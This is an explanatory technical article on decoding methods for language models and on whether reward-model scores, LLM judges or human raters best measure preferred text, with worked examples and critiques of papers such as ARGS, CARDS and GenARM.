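# Evaluating decoding methods for preferred text: human judgments and reward-model scores

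## Decoding methods, reward models and measures of preference

A decoding method is a procedure for generating text from a language model's probabilities. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The decoding method picks one, appends it and feeds the longer text back to the model, repeating until it picks an end marker or the text reaches its length limit. The choice of method doesn't change the model's weights, but it can determine whether the output is a readable story or a loop of repeated phrases.

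Older decoding methods use only the model's own probabilities. Many newer ones are what Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, call guided decoding, in which an outside score adjusts the choice of tokens. That score often comes from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict how much people would prefer a text. The aim is to produce text that readers like better, but checking whether they do takes some care, because researchers often use the same score to guide the text and to evaluate it.

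### From probabilities to text

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks an assistant "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and the reply so far is "Yes, but cool it". Suppose also that the model gives these probabilities for the next token: "first" 0.50, "quickly" 0.30, "down" 0.15, "off" 0.05. All numbers in the rice example are invented.

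Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it continues with "first". Temperature sampling draws a token at random after using a parameter t to sharpen or flatten the distribution. It divides the model's raw scores by t before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. With t = 0.5, the four tokens get probabilities of 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, so the draw is close to greedy. With t = 2, they get 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12.

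Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes the least probable tokens instead. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from the set. At p = 0.9 the set is "first", "quickly" and "down", which total 0.95, so "off" can no longer be drawn. The set shrinks to one or two tokens when they hold nearly all the probability and grows to hundreds when many continuations are plausible.

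Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling because aiming for the most probable text, the obvious goal, worked badly for open-ended writing. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up often enough to make a passage incoherent. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) argues more broadly that a model's probabilities do not reliably match human preferences. A method that aims at preferred text therefore needs some target besides probability.

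### Three ways to steer the choice

Here, the base model is the language model whose output a method decodes, and the steering model is the reward model, metric or judge that supplies the other target.

Best-of-n, the simplest arrangement, draws n complete texts from the base model, has the steering model score each one, and returns the text with the highest score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that this needs only samples, so it works on a commercial model that returns text but no probabilities. The steering model can be a reward model or an LLM judge, meaning a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts. The method requires n full generations per prompt. Larger n also moves the output further from what the base model would normally write, though slowly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues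 (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The bound is about 0.64 at n = 4 and 3.9 at n = 128.

Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the text is still growing. In the form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set out, and that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used in a much-copied version, each candidate token gets the score

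log P(token | text so far) + w × r(text so far + token)

where r is the reward model's number for the partial text and w sets how much it counts. Back to the rice. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to "Yes, but cool it first" and 1.0 to "Yes, but cool it quickly". With w = 0 the method is ordinary greedy decoding and "first" wins. With w = 1 the two scores are −0.49 and −0.20, and "quickly" wins. The switch happens at w ≈ 0.64.

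Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the token-level rule is a heuristic. A standard reward model scores complete texts, and the right reward for an unfinished reply would have to average over every way of finishing it, which nobody can compute. Best-of-n avoids this problem by scoring only complete replies.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) traces to statistical machine translation, needs no reward model at all. It samples a set S of texts and gives each candidate h its average similarity to them:

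score(h) = (1/|S|) × Σ u(h, s), summed over the texts s in S

Here u is a similarity metric, often one built to grade translations against a human reference. The method selects the candidate with the highest average. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes this candidate as the text at the centre of the samples. A candidate far from all the others is not chosen, however probable it is. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence, requiring about 16,000 comparisons for each sentence and metric.

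Suppose the base model finishes four replies about the rice, labelled A, B, C and D. For MBR, assume the pairwise similarities are 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, 0.7 for B and C, 0.3 for A and D, 0.3 for B and D, and 0.2 for C and D.

| Candidate | Reward | Mean similarity to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, but cool it quickly and freeze it the same day." | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| B: "Yes, but cool it quickly, then freeze it in small portions." | 0.9 | 0.60 |
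| C: "Yes, you can freeze it." | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| D: "Great question! Frozen rice is a wonderful time-saver for busy families." | 1.9 | 0.27 |

Best-of-4 returns D and MBR returns B. D has the higher reward-model score, 1.9 to 0.9, and B has the higher similarity score, 0.60 to 0.27. Each method necessarily wins on the quantity it maximised, so neither result shows which reply a person with a pan of leftover rice would prefer.

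### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The rewards in that table usually come from human choices between pairs of texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, hired labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer with a single numerical output, and trained it to predict the labelers' picks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

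The link between a single number per text and a choice between two texts is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The predicted preference between texts A and B depends only on the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B), which is the log odds that A is chosen. Equal rewards predict an even split, a lead of 1 for A predicts that 73% of choices go to A, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model places the chosen text 1 point ahead, and 1.31, with a stronger correction, if it places it 1 point behind.

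This is a fairly strict assumption about people. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A has to beat C about 78% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) use this example in *Preference learning made easy* to show how restrictive the formula is. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition: a set of preferences fits a single score per text only if the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. People who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A violate this condition. So do people whose preferences have a consistent order but who choose A over C only 60% of the time in the example above. Researchers fit the model anyway, and the resulting scores approximate these preferences as closely as the model allows.

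A reward model that fits human preferences well may still reflect more than the content of the text. A consistent preference for a familiar format or a short answer satisfies the loop condition, so the model can learn it as accurately as a preference about content.

#### The missing zero

Take any reward model and add a constant to all its scores for one prompt, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. In symbols, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt and y the text. Then

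r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and no prediction changes. Raise all four rice rewards by 100 and D still wins best-of-4, with the same predicted odds against each rival. The training loss does not change either, so the data give no reason to choose one version over the other. Eisenstein and colleagues call the model underdetermined for this reason. (A reward model trained on labels for single texts, such as "toxic" or "factually correct", does not have the problem.)

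A reward has no natural zero, so a mean reward of 2.3 is uninformative on its own. Percentage changes are misleading because they depend on where zero is set. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is a gain of 20%, but if 10 is added to every score, the same improvement, from 12.0 to 12.4, is a gain of about 3%. The difference between two methods is still meaningful if they answer the same prompts and are scored by the same reward model, because the prompt-dependent term c(x) cancels for each prompt. If the methods answer different prompts, c(x) does not cancel, and the comparison may reflect the prompts more than the texts.

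Developers set the zero point for reward-model scores by convention. The summarisation researchers shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with replies its labelers had written. Each shift adds the same constant to every score, so the offsets that vary from prompt to prompt remain.

Those offsets may carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to select the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each prompt's scores the average score of some reference responses. The subtraction left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a human helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Trained reward models evidently learn something useful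 about which prompts tend to have good answers, even though Bradley-Terry training does not require this. The offsets make no difference when comparing decoding methods on the same prompts.

### Measures of preference

Mean reward is the average of the reward model's scores for a method's texts over a set of test prompts, and mean gain is the difference between two methods' mean rewards. The pairwise win rate is the share of prompts on which one method's text beats the other's. People, an LLM judge or a reward model can decide each pair. With a reward model, the text with the higher score wins.

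Zhang and Ranganath argue that evaluations should measure win rate. They require that the score for a pair of texts rise with the probability that people prefer the first, and that an evaluation across many prompts and texts weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate meets both requirements, if the term also covers averages of an increasing function of the preference probabilities. Under this broader definition, the mean gain in reward is a win rate if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because it then equals the average log odds of winning. But log odds are unbounded, unlike probabilities, so one very large margin can outweigh many small losses.

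Mean reward and win rate can favor different decoding methods. Suppose a new method and an old one answer the same four prompts, and the differences in reward, new minus old, are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and +3.0. The new method's mean gain is 2.4/4 = 0.6, but it wins on only one of the four prompts, a win rate of 25%.

A third measure, the expected share of votes, falls between these two. Suppose the reward model is right about everyone's preferences and one randomly chosen person judges each prompt. The new method has a 45% chance of winning each of the first three prompts and a 95% chance of winning the last, so its expected share of the votes is 58%. If a large panel decided each prompt by majority, it would win only 25% of the prompts. With the same texts and preferences, the new method can therefore win or lose depending on whether the evaluator averages margins, counts votes or counts prompts.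 Its favorable results also depend on the +3.0 margin, which might reflect a reply that succeeded where the other method failed, or a stock phrase such as "Great question!" that the reward model overrates. Someone has to read the text to find out which, because the average is the same in either case.

Evaluators must also choose how to treat ties. They can drop them, count each as half a win, or report a win-or-tie rate, the share of prompts on which a method's text is rated better than or equal to its rival's. A win-or-tie rate makes a method look stronger than it is. If two evenly matched methods each have 30 wins, 40 ties and 30 losses, both get a rate of 70%. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grade pairs of replies from 1 to 10 on 300 prompts, and reports average win-or-tie rates of 67% to 70% against three baselines. A rate of 67% means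 that the method lost on 33% of prompts. If more than about a third of the comparisons were ties, it did not win more often than it lost. Evaluators therefore need to state how they treated ties alongside any win rate.

In graded rating, raters mark each text on its own, using a fixed scale such as the 1-to-7 scale that both OpenAI teams used alongside their win rates. In the summarisation study, raters gave separate marks for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Translation researchers often use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained raters mark individual errors, which add up to a penalty. In the version that Kovacs and colleagues used, the penalty runs from 0 to 25, and lower is better. Unlike a win rate, grades can show that both texts are poor, or that the preferred text reads well but gets the facts wrong. They also bring back the problem with averages,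 since a mean grade treats a step from 2 to 3 as equal to a step from 6 to 7, and raters may not consider those steps equal.

### Who should judge

For steered text, deciding who or what should judge is harder than choosing a measure. Once a steering model has selected a text for its high score, that score is expected and may no longer be good evidence of quality. Schweisthal and colleagues ran best-of-n on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. They found that as n increased, the reward of the selected answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, an example of over-optimisation. Summaries, conversations and stories have no answer key that would reveal such a gap between reward and quality.

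Researchers have three ways to test whether a decoding method produces text that people prefer. The first is to score the texts with a reward model, usually the one that steered the decoding, which is fast, cheap and exactly repeatable. The second is to ask people, which measures their preferences directly but is expensive, and raters disagree. The third is to use a separate judge, either a different reward model or an LLM that had no part in the decoding. Eisenstein and colleagues used both kinds of judge. They scored their texts with a larger reward model, but worried that its errors might match those of the smaller ones because all had learned from the same human comparisons. They therefore also had PaLM 2, a general Google model that had never seen that data, compare the pairs.

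## The case for reporting reward-model scores

A team that steers its decoding with a reward model already has a scorer, and can score every text it generates with little extra compute. The base model needs 128 forward passes to write a 128-token reply, while the reward model needs only one to score it. For best-of-20 with 7-billion-parameter models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, counted 2,560 passes to generate the candidates and 20 to score them, less than 1% of the total.

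Scoring every test prompt makes small differences between methods detectable. HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants, has 12,500 test prompts. If two methods are evenly matched, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points over 300 prompts and about 0.45 over all 12,500. A reward model with published weights also makes the result repeatable, because it will give the same text the same score years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial LLM judge and researchers cannot reassemble an earlier panel of human raters.

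Reward-guided decoding searches for text with a high reward, and its designers need to know whether the search works. The only direct measure is the score from the reward model that guides the decoding. If that score doesn't rise, any improvement that readers notice must have come from something other than the search.

The reward is also grounded in many human choices (112,000 in the training part of HH-RLHF), far more than most teams would collect to compare two decoding methods. A reward model will misjudge individual pairs, but over thousands of prompts the random errors largely cancel. On this view, mean reward is an indirect human evaluation, with less noise than a fresh one would have. This holds only if the errors are random, because errors that favor the same kind of text on every prompt don't cancel.

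### ARGS: one reward model, three jobs

ARGS, the token-level method that Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, illustrates this reasoning. At each step, it takes the k most probable next tokens, adds w times the reward to each one's base-model score, and keeps the token with the highest total. (A second version picks one of these tokens at random, with higher totals giving a higher probability.) Each generated token therefore requires one pass through the base model and k through the reward model.

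For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the replies that crowd workers had preferred in HH-RLHF. They then trained a reward model from that fine-tuned model, using both the preferred and rejected replies. It picked the preferred reply in 74.58% of validation pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They used the same reward model to steer the decoding, to choose w = 1.5 and k = 10 from validation scores, and to score the finished replies to the test prompts.

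The headline result was a 19.56% rise in mean reward over greedy decoding. The detailed results give means of 5.732 and 6.872, a gain of 1.14 points, or 19.9%. Because a reward has no natural zero, only the 1.14 is informative, and the percentage is misleading. When Khanov and colleagues repeated the experiment without first fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, the mean rose from 3.981 to 5.026. That is a smaller gain, 1.05 points, but a larger percentage, 26%, because the starting mean was lower. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) prove in *GenARM* that any Bradley-Terry reward can be rewritten as the logarithm of a probability without changing any predicted preference. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so the same improvement would then be a move from one negative number to a less negative one, and a percentage rise would have no sensible meaning.

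As well as reporting reward-model scores, Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of replies from 1 to 10 on 300 random test prompts, in random order, and reported how often ARGS won or tied. They compared ARGS with greedy decoding, top-p sampling, top-k sampling (which draws from the k most probable tokens) and contrastive search (which penalises tokens that would make the text repeat itself). The last column below is 100% minus the win-or-tie rate.

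| Rival | Rival's mean reward | ARGS's lead in reward | ARGS wins or ties, by GPT-4 | ARGS loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.732 | 1.140 | 64.33% | 35.67% |
| Top-k | 5.476 | 1.396 | 54.33% | 45.67% |
| Contrastive | 5.245 | 1.627 | 62.00% | 38.00% |
| Top-p | 5.117 | 1.755 | 55.33% | 44.67% |

ARGS's win over greedy decoding looks solid, because ties would have to make up 29% of the comparisons before its wins fell to the level of its losses. Against top-k sampling, 9% would be enough. Xu and colleagues later used the same GPT-4 instructions on the same kind of prompts and found ties in 5% to 8% of comparisons. If 8% of the top-k comparisons were ties, ARGS would have won 46.3% and lost 45.7%. Top-k's own win-or-tie rate would be 53.7%, too close to ARGS's 54.3% for either to look like a victory.

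Of the four methods compared with ARGS, greedy decoding came closest to it on mean reward but did worst against it in GPT-4's grades. Top-p sampling had the lowest mean reward of the four, yet GPT-4 graded it nearly as well as ARGS. One plausible reason is repetition, since greedy decoding also scored lowest on a measure of varied wording, and repetition may have lowered the reward model's scores less than GPT-4's grades. The exact order of the four is uncertain, with only 300 prompts and an unknown number of ties. But none of the four used the reward model, so nothing had inflated their scores, and mean reward still ranked them differently from GPT-4.

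The size of the lead is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's grades. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 1.755 on every prompt would mean that ARGS beats top-p sampling 85% of the time, but GPT-4's grades put its win rate at 55% at most. A few very large leads could explain part of the gap, since they raise the mean without adding many wins. The decoding may also have inflated the reward by selecting text that the reward model overrates.

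One of the sample replies suggests what such text looks like. A user asked which materials to look for in a light winter glove. Greedy decoding produced a reply asking the user to explain what "winter glove" means. The ARGS reply recommended leather, then gave seven sentences in a row beginning "They are also", the last five of which repeated earlier praise. Most people would probably still choose the ARGS reply, since it at least answers the question, but they might not rate it very highly.

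### Why score with the steering model?

Li and colleagues give a reason to report reward-model scores. Their method, CARDS, builds a reply from short segments. The base model generates text until the next token is uncertain, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase, and the algorithm cuts the text there. The reward model then scores everything up to the cut. If the score r reaches a threshold τ, the algorithm keeps the segment. If r is below τ, the algorithm keeps the segment with probability e^((r − τ)/β). If it rejects the segment, the base model generates another. With their setting of β = 0.7, the algorithm keeps a segment half a point below the threshold about 49% of the time. The threshold rises towards a final target as the reply grows.

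They scored the replies with the same reward model that had steered them, to measure how well the replies matched that model's preferences. They argue that scores from other reward models may be uninformative because each model represents slightly different preferences. This argument has some merit if the question is how well the search works, since a method designed to satisfy one set of preferences shouldn't lose marks for missing another. But if the question is whether people prefer the text, the same argument gives a reason to doubt the scores, because two reward models that disagree too much for one to check the other can't both be good stand-ins for human preference.

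The comparison with ARGS has a further weakness. Li and colleagues write that they set the final target slightly above ARGS's reward score to make sure that CARDS would beat the earlier methods on reward. The target was 8.5 for the LLaMA model, where ARGS scored 7.85, and 9.0 for Mistral-7B, where ARGS scored 8.85. The CARDS lead in reward is thus partly a result of the target its designers chose, and it shows little more than that the algorithm can reach that target.

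To their credit, they also ran the check they had doubts about, scoring each model's replies with the reward model that had steered the other. The table shows these scores beside the GPT-4 grades from their main experiment. RAIN, a rival method, steers with the base model's evaluation of its own text instead of a separate reward model. Scores are comparable only within a column for one base model.

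| Base model and method | Steering reward model | Other reward model | GPT-4 grade (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no steering | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-7B, ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 |
| LLaMA-7B, RAIN | 7.56 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| LLaMA-7B, CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 |
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral-7B, ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| Mistral-7B, RAIN | 7.64 | 5.27 | 7.30 |
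| Mistral-7B, CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

On LLaMA-7B, every steered method scores above the unsteered model in all three columns, though RAIN overtakes CARDS on the reward model that wasn't used to steer CARDS. On Mistral-7B, CARDS gained 7.44 points on the reward model that steered it and 0.09 on the other, while ARGS gained 3.80 on the first and lost 4.00 on the second. The second reward model may be wrong about ARGS, because GPT-4 graded the ARGS replies half a point higher than the unsteered ones. That supports Li and colleagues' suspicion of substitute reward models. It doesn't justify taking the 7.44-point gain at face value, because the corresponding gain on GPT-4's ten-point scale was 0.60.

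The steering score was a better measure of changes within one method. When Li and colleagues processed several replies at once to save time, which makes the cuts between segments less precise, the mean reward on Mistral-7B dropped from 12.17 for single replies to 10.78 for batches of two and 9.74 for batches of four. Grades from Anthropic's Claude 3 also fell, from 8.12 to 8.01 to 7.92. GPT-4's grades fell from 7.66 to 7.41, then rose slightly to 7.48. A developer could have used the reward score to determine correctly that batching hurt quality, but not how much.

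A fixed reward model gives the same text the same score, but two teams testing the same method can still report different scores because they may generate different text. For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used the base model and reward model that the ARGS team had released, on the same dataset. Their score for the unsteered model was 5.80, close to the original 5.73, but their score for ARGS was 7.85, where Khanov and colleagues had reported 6.87. That difference is nearly as large as the whole gain in the original paper. The settings probably differed. The call counts in the CARDS paper imply 40 candidates for each token, against 10 in the main ARGS results, although Khanov and colleagues had found that this number mattered little.

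### What later papers report

By 2025 some decoding papers no longer presented the reward score as their main result. GenARM replaces the usual reward model with one that has the form of a language model. Xu and colleagues define the reward of a whole reply as the sum of the log probabilities that this reward model gives to its tokens, and train it on the same human comparisons and with the same loss as the usual kind. It gives a separate reward to every possible next token in a single pass. They used the same base model, dataset, GPT-4 instructions and number of prompts (300) as ARGS, but reported wins, ties and losses. GenARM beat ARGS on 65.33% of prompts, tied on 8.22% and lost on 26.44%.

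Separate win, tie and loss rates are useful in the comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the base model itself on human comparisons instead of steering it. GenARM won on 48.00% of prompts, tied on 6.89% and lost on 45.11%, which is close to an even match. A combined win-or-tie rate of 55% would have looked more impressive. ARGS lost to DPO on 70.67% of prompts.

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, January 2026) follows the same practice. It prompts the base model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, then measures the gap between the log probabilities the two versions give each token of a human-rated reply. The tokens with the widest gaps get a positive reward if people preferred the reply and a negative one if they rejected it. A smaller model learns from these rewards to guide the base model. The main results are again wins, ties and losses on 300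 HH-RLHF prompts, now with GPT-4o as the judge. Against GenARM, LLMdoctor wins 58.5%, ties 7.2% and loses 34.3%. A method of this kind has no conventional reward model whose score its designers could report.

The switch to LLM judges makes results harder to compare across papers. GPT-4 judged that CARDS won or tied against DPO on 79% of prompts in Li and colleagues' paper, but on 46% in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Each team used its own DPO model and slightly different instructions to GPT-4, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they can't be combined. The main comparisons in both newer papers rely on an LLM judge, with no human raters. Khanov and colleagues had justified their LLM judge by citing over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people, which supports using a separate judge rather than the reward score.

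### Does accuracy on fixed pairs justify trust?

Defenders of reward-model scores can attribute much of this criticism to weak reward models. The reward model in ARGS misranked one in four validation pairs. If accuracy on human-labelled pairs predicts how useful a reward model is in practice, a more accurate model should give a trustworthy score.

The best evidence for the premise comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing gets 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A small sixth group has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested 113 reward models on the benchmark. Separately, they had one language model write 16 answers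 to each question in seven well-known tests, and graded the answer that each reward model scored highest. Across the 113 models, the correlation between the benchmark score and this best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

That result is strong, and it covers exactly the case where a reward model selects finished texts. But the correlation is mainly about picking correct answers, because six of the seven tests have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, and only AlpacaEval 2 measures which reply a judge would prefer.

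The other, more basic limit is that the study shows an accurate reward model is good at selecting texts, but not that its score is a good measure of the texts it selects. Best-of-n raises the steering score whatever the steering model is. If a "reward model" gave every text a random number from a normal distribution, best-of-n with n = 16 would raise the average score by about 1.77 standard deviations without improving the texts. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the chosen answers independently.

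Malik and colleagues also tried 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where the language model's weights change to raise the reward. Benchmark accuracy predicted the results much less well there. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they were derived from a different language model than the one being trained. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for this use but not sufficient.

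In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested which measures of a reward model best predict human votes on a language model trained with it. They used each of nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected replies from 16 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written for each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each reward model's choices, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Of all the measures they tried, a reward model's accuracy on human-labelled pairs best predicted how well its copy did with voters. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot.

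This result is about training, not decoding, though the first step, choosing the best of 16, is the same as in best-of-n. The correlation also covers only nine models. The untrained Llama model had an Arena score of 1178. The best copy reached 1216, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine scored between 1172 and 1176, slightly below the untrained model. The intervals overlap, so these four copies were probably no worse, but training on the choices of four popular reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect.

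Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy on single pairs matters most when a reward model has to choose between individual replies. For comparing whole systems, what matters is whether average scores put the systems in the right order. A reward model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with human votes on only 56.6% of pairs, the lowest result of all, yet its ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. Eurus-RM-7B was right on 62.0% of pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.65. A baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, apparently a rule about length, was right on 59.8% of pairs, more than several real reward models, but its ranking had a correlation of just 0.34.

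Pair accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of whether a reward model can rank systems. A model with mediocre pair accuracy may still rank systems well, consistent with the argument from averaging. But those 20 systems were ordinary chatbots, and none of them used the reward model that later ranked it to generate text. The ranking correlation therefore supports scoring text with a reward model only when that same model did not steer the text's generation.

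### Unfinished replies

The accuracy figures are also less informative for methods that steer token by token. ARGS, for example, uses its reward model to score partial replies, and the model's 74.58% accuracy on finished replies doesn't show how often those scores favor the better continuation.

Li and colleagues compared ways of splitting HH-RLHF replies into segments and found that the reward model's accuracy depended on where the segments ended. When they ended where the base model became uncertain, the reward model was nearly as accurate as on full replies, and its scores for the opening of a reply correlated well with its scores for the whole. It was less accurate on segments of fixed length, which can stop in the middle of a phrase. ARGS runs its reward model after every token, so most of the fragments it scores end at similarly unfavorable points.

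When Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on a newer family of base models with prompts that call for longer answers, the original setting of w = 1.5 produced gibberish. They reduced w to 0.4, the largest value that avoided it, and suspect that errors on partial replies caused the problem. They also used a different reward model. Its scores may have had a wider spread, which alone could require a smaller w.

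Errors of this kind damage the steering more than the final score, since the final score is computed on a finished reply. They also give the steering model's score some value as a test of token-level methods. Khanov and colleagues found that mean reward rose with w only up to a point and then declined, probably because the algorithm favored short-term rewards at the expense of the whole reply. Best-of-n can't show this kind of decline, because it chooses among finished replies by the same score it reports, so increasing n by adding candidates to the same set can never lower that score.

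## The case for human judgments

The most direct way to find out which texts people prefer is to ask them. A reward-model score only predicts their answer, and decoding that searches for high scores is likely to select texts that the reward model guiding it overrates.

Suppose a text's score is s = q + e, where q is how much people would like the text and e is the steering model's error. Choosing texts with a high s favors both a high q and a high e. If the same model then scores the chosen texts, its average includes both gains, with no way to separate them. A second reward model has different errors, so its average leaves out the part of e that it doesn't share. If the two models share much of e, as Eisenstein and colleagues feared of their own reward models, their agreement will look like confirmation even though both averages include the shared error. Human raters make mistakes too, but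 they had no part in choosing the texts, and someone who asked how to freeze leftover rice will notice if a reply that begins "Great question!" never explains how.

Finding out what people think of decoded text requires new ratings of that text. The human choices in HH-RLHF can't replace them, because the crowd workers judged other texts. None of them saw the repetitive ARGS reply about winter gloves, for example.

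This argument is weaker if researchers let raters rush. A rater who skims hundreds of pairs may pick the longer or more confident reply. If earlier raters did the same, the reward model has learned that preference from them, and the new ratings will repeat its error instead of exposing it.

### Running a comparison study

Researchers compare two decoding methods by running both on the same base model and prompts, with settings they fixed in advance on other prompts. Raters see the two texts for each prompt side by side, without knowing which method produced which. The order is random so that a rater who tends to prefer the first text doesn't consistently favor one method. Written criteria explain what counts as better, and practice examples show raters how to apply them. Raters can also call a tie. Otherwise they would have to guess when they saw no difference, and the results would not show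 how often the choice of method matters.

In *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation into Chinese, researchers collected translations of each sentence from six systems and had annotators compare all 15 possible pairs on several criteria and overall. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. *FiRE* attributes the strong agreement among annotators to the pairwise format, since choosing between two texts on a stated criterion is easier than scoring one text. Annotators were most willing to name a winner when judging overall quality, perhaps because small differences on several criteria add up.

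Comparing every pair of methods takes 15 pairings for six methods and 45 for ten. Raters can save time by scoring several texts shown together. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this with professional translators, who scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Showing three translations together instead of one cut the average time per passage by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same text also fell, from 20.0 to 17.0 points. The researchers shuffled the order on screen, and position made very little difference. However, a translation consistently scored slightly lower beside a stronger one, so it is safest to show every method alongside the same competing methods.

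In a smaller test with one translation on screen at a time, Zouhar and colleagues also reduced disagreement between translators by adding clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a scale with written descriptions. On that scale, 85 to 100 means that the translation is natural, conveys the full meaning and needs little or no proofreading, while 45 to 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision. The average gap between translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although each passage took about 16 seconds longer. The team also included some translations twice to check each translator's consistency, and the same translator's two scores differed by 5.5 points on average. A study needs at least to have several raters judge a shared subset, because a 55% win rate is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether two raters would usually pick the same text.

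### OpenAI's summarisation protocol

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives an unusually open account of how the researchers managed their raters, though it is old for this field and compared trained models rather than decoding methods. The OpenAI team wanted to avoid a problem from an earlier project on learning from human feedback, where the labelers thought the summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

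The researchers asked labelers to compare summaries instead of scoring them, and gave them a specific criterion, which was how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. They hired labelers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The researchers also kept measuring how often labelers agreed with them.

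On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. These figures are too close to show that either group was more consistent, but they suggest that the labelers applied the criterion about as well as the people who wrote it. The researchers' disagreements also show that the task was hard. If every pair had one better summary and the researchers made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each picked the better summary about 84% of the time.

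Raters can agree closely with researchers without reflecting what readers want. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. Training makes raters more consistent but less like ordinary Reddit users, who might prefer a funny summary to a faithful one. Anyone reporting a human win rate should therefore explain who the raters were and what they were told to look for.

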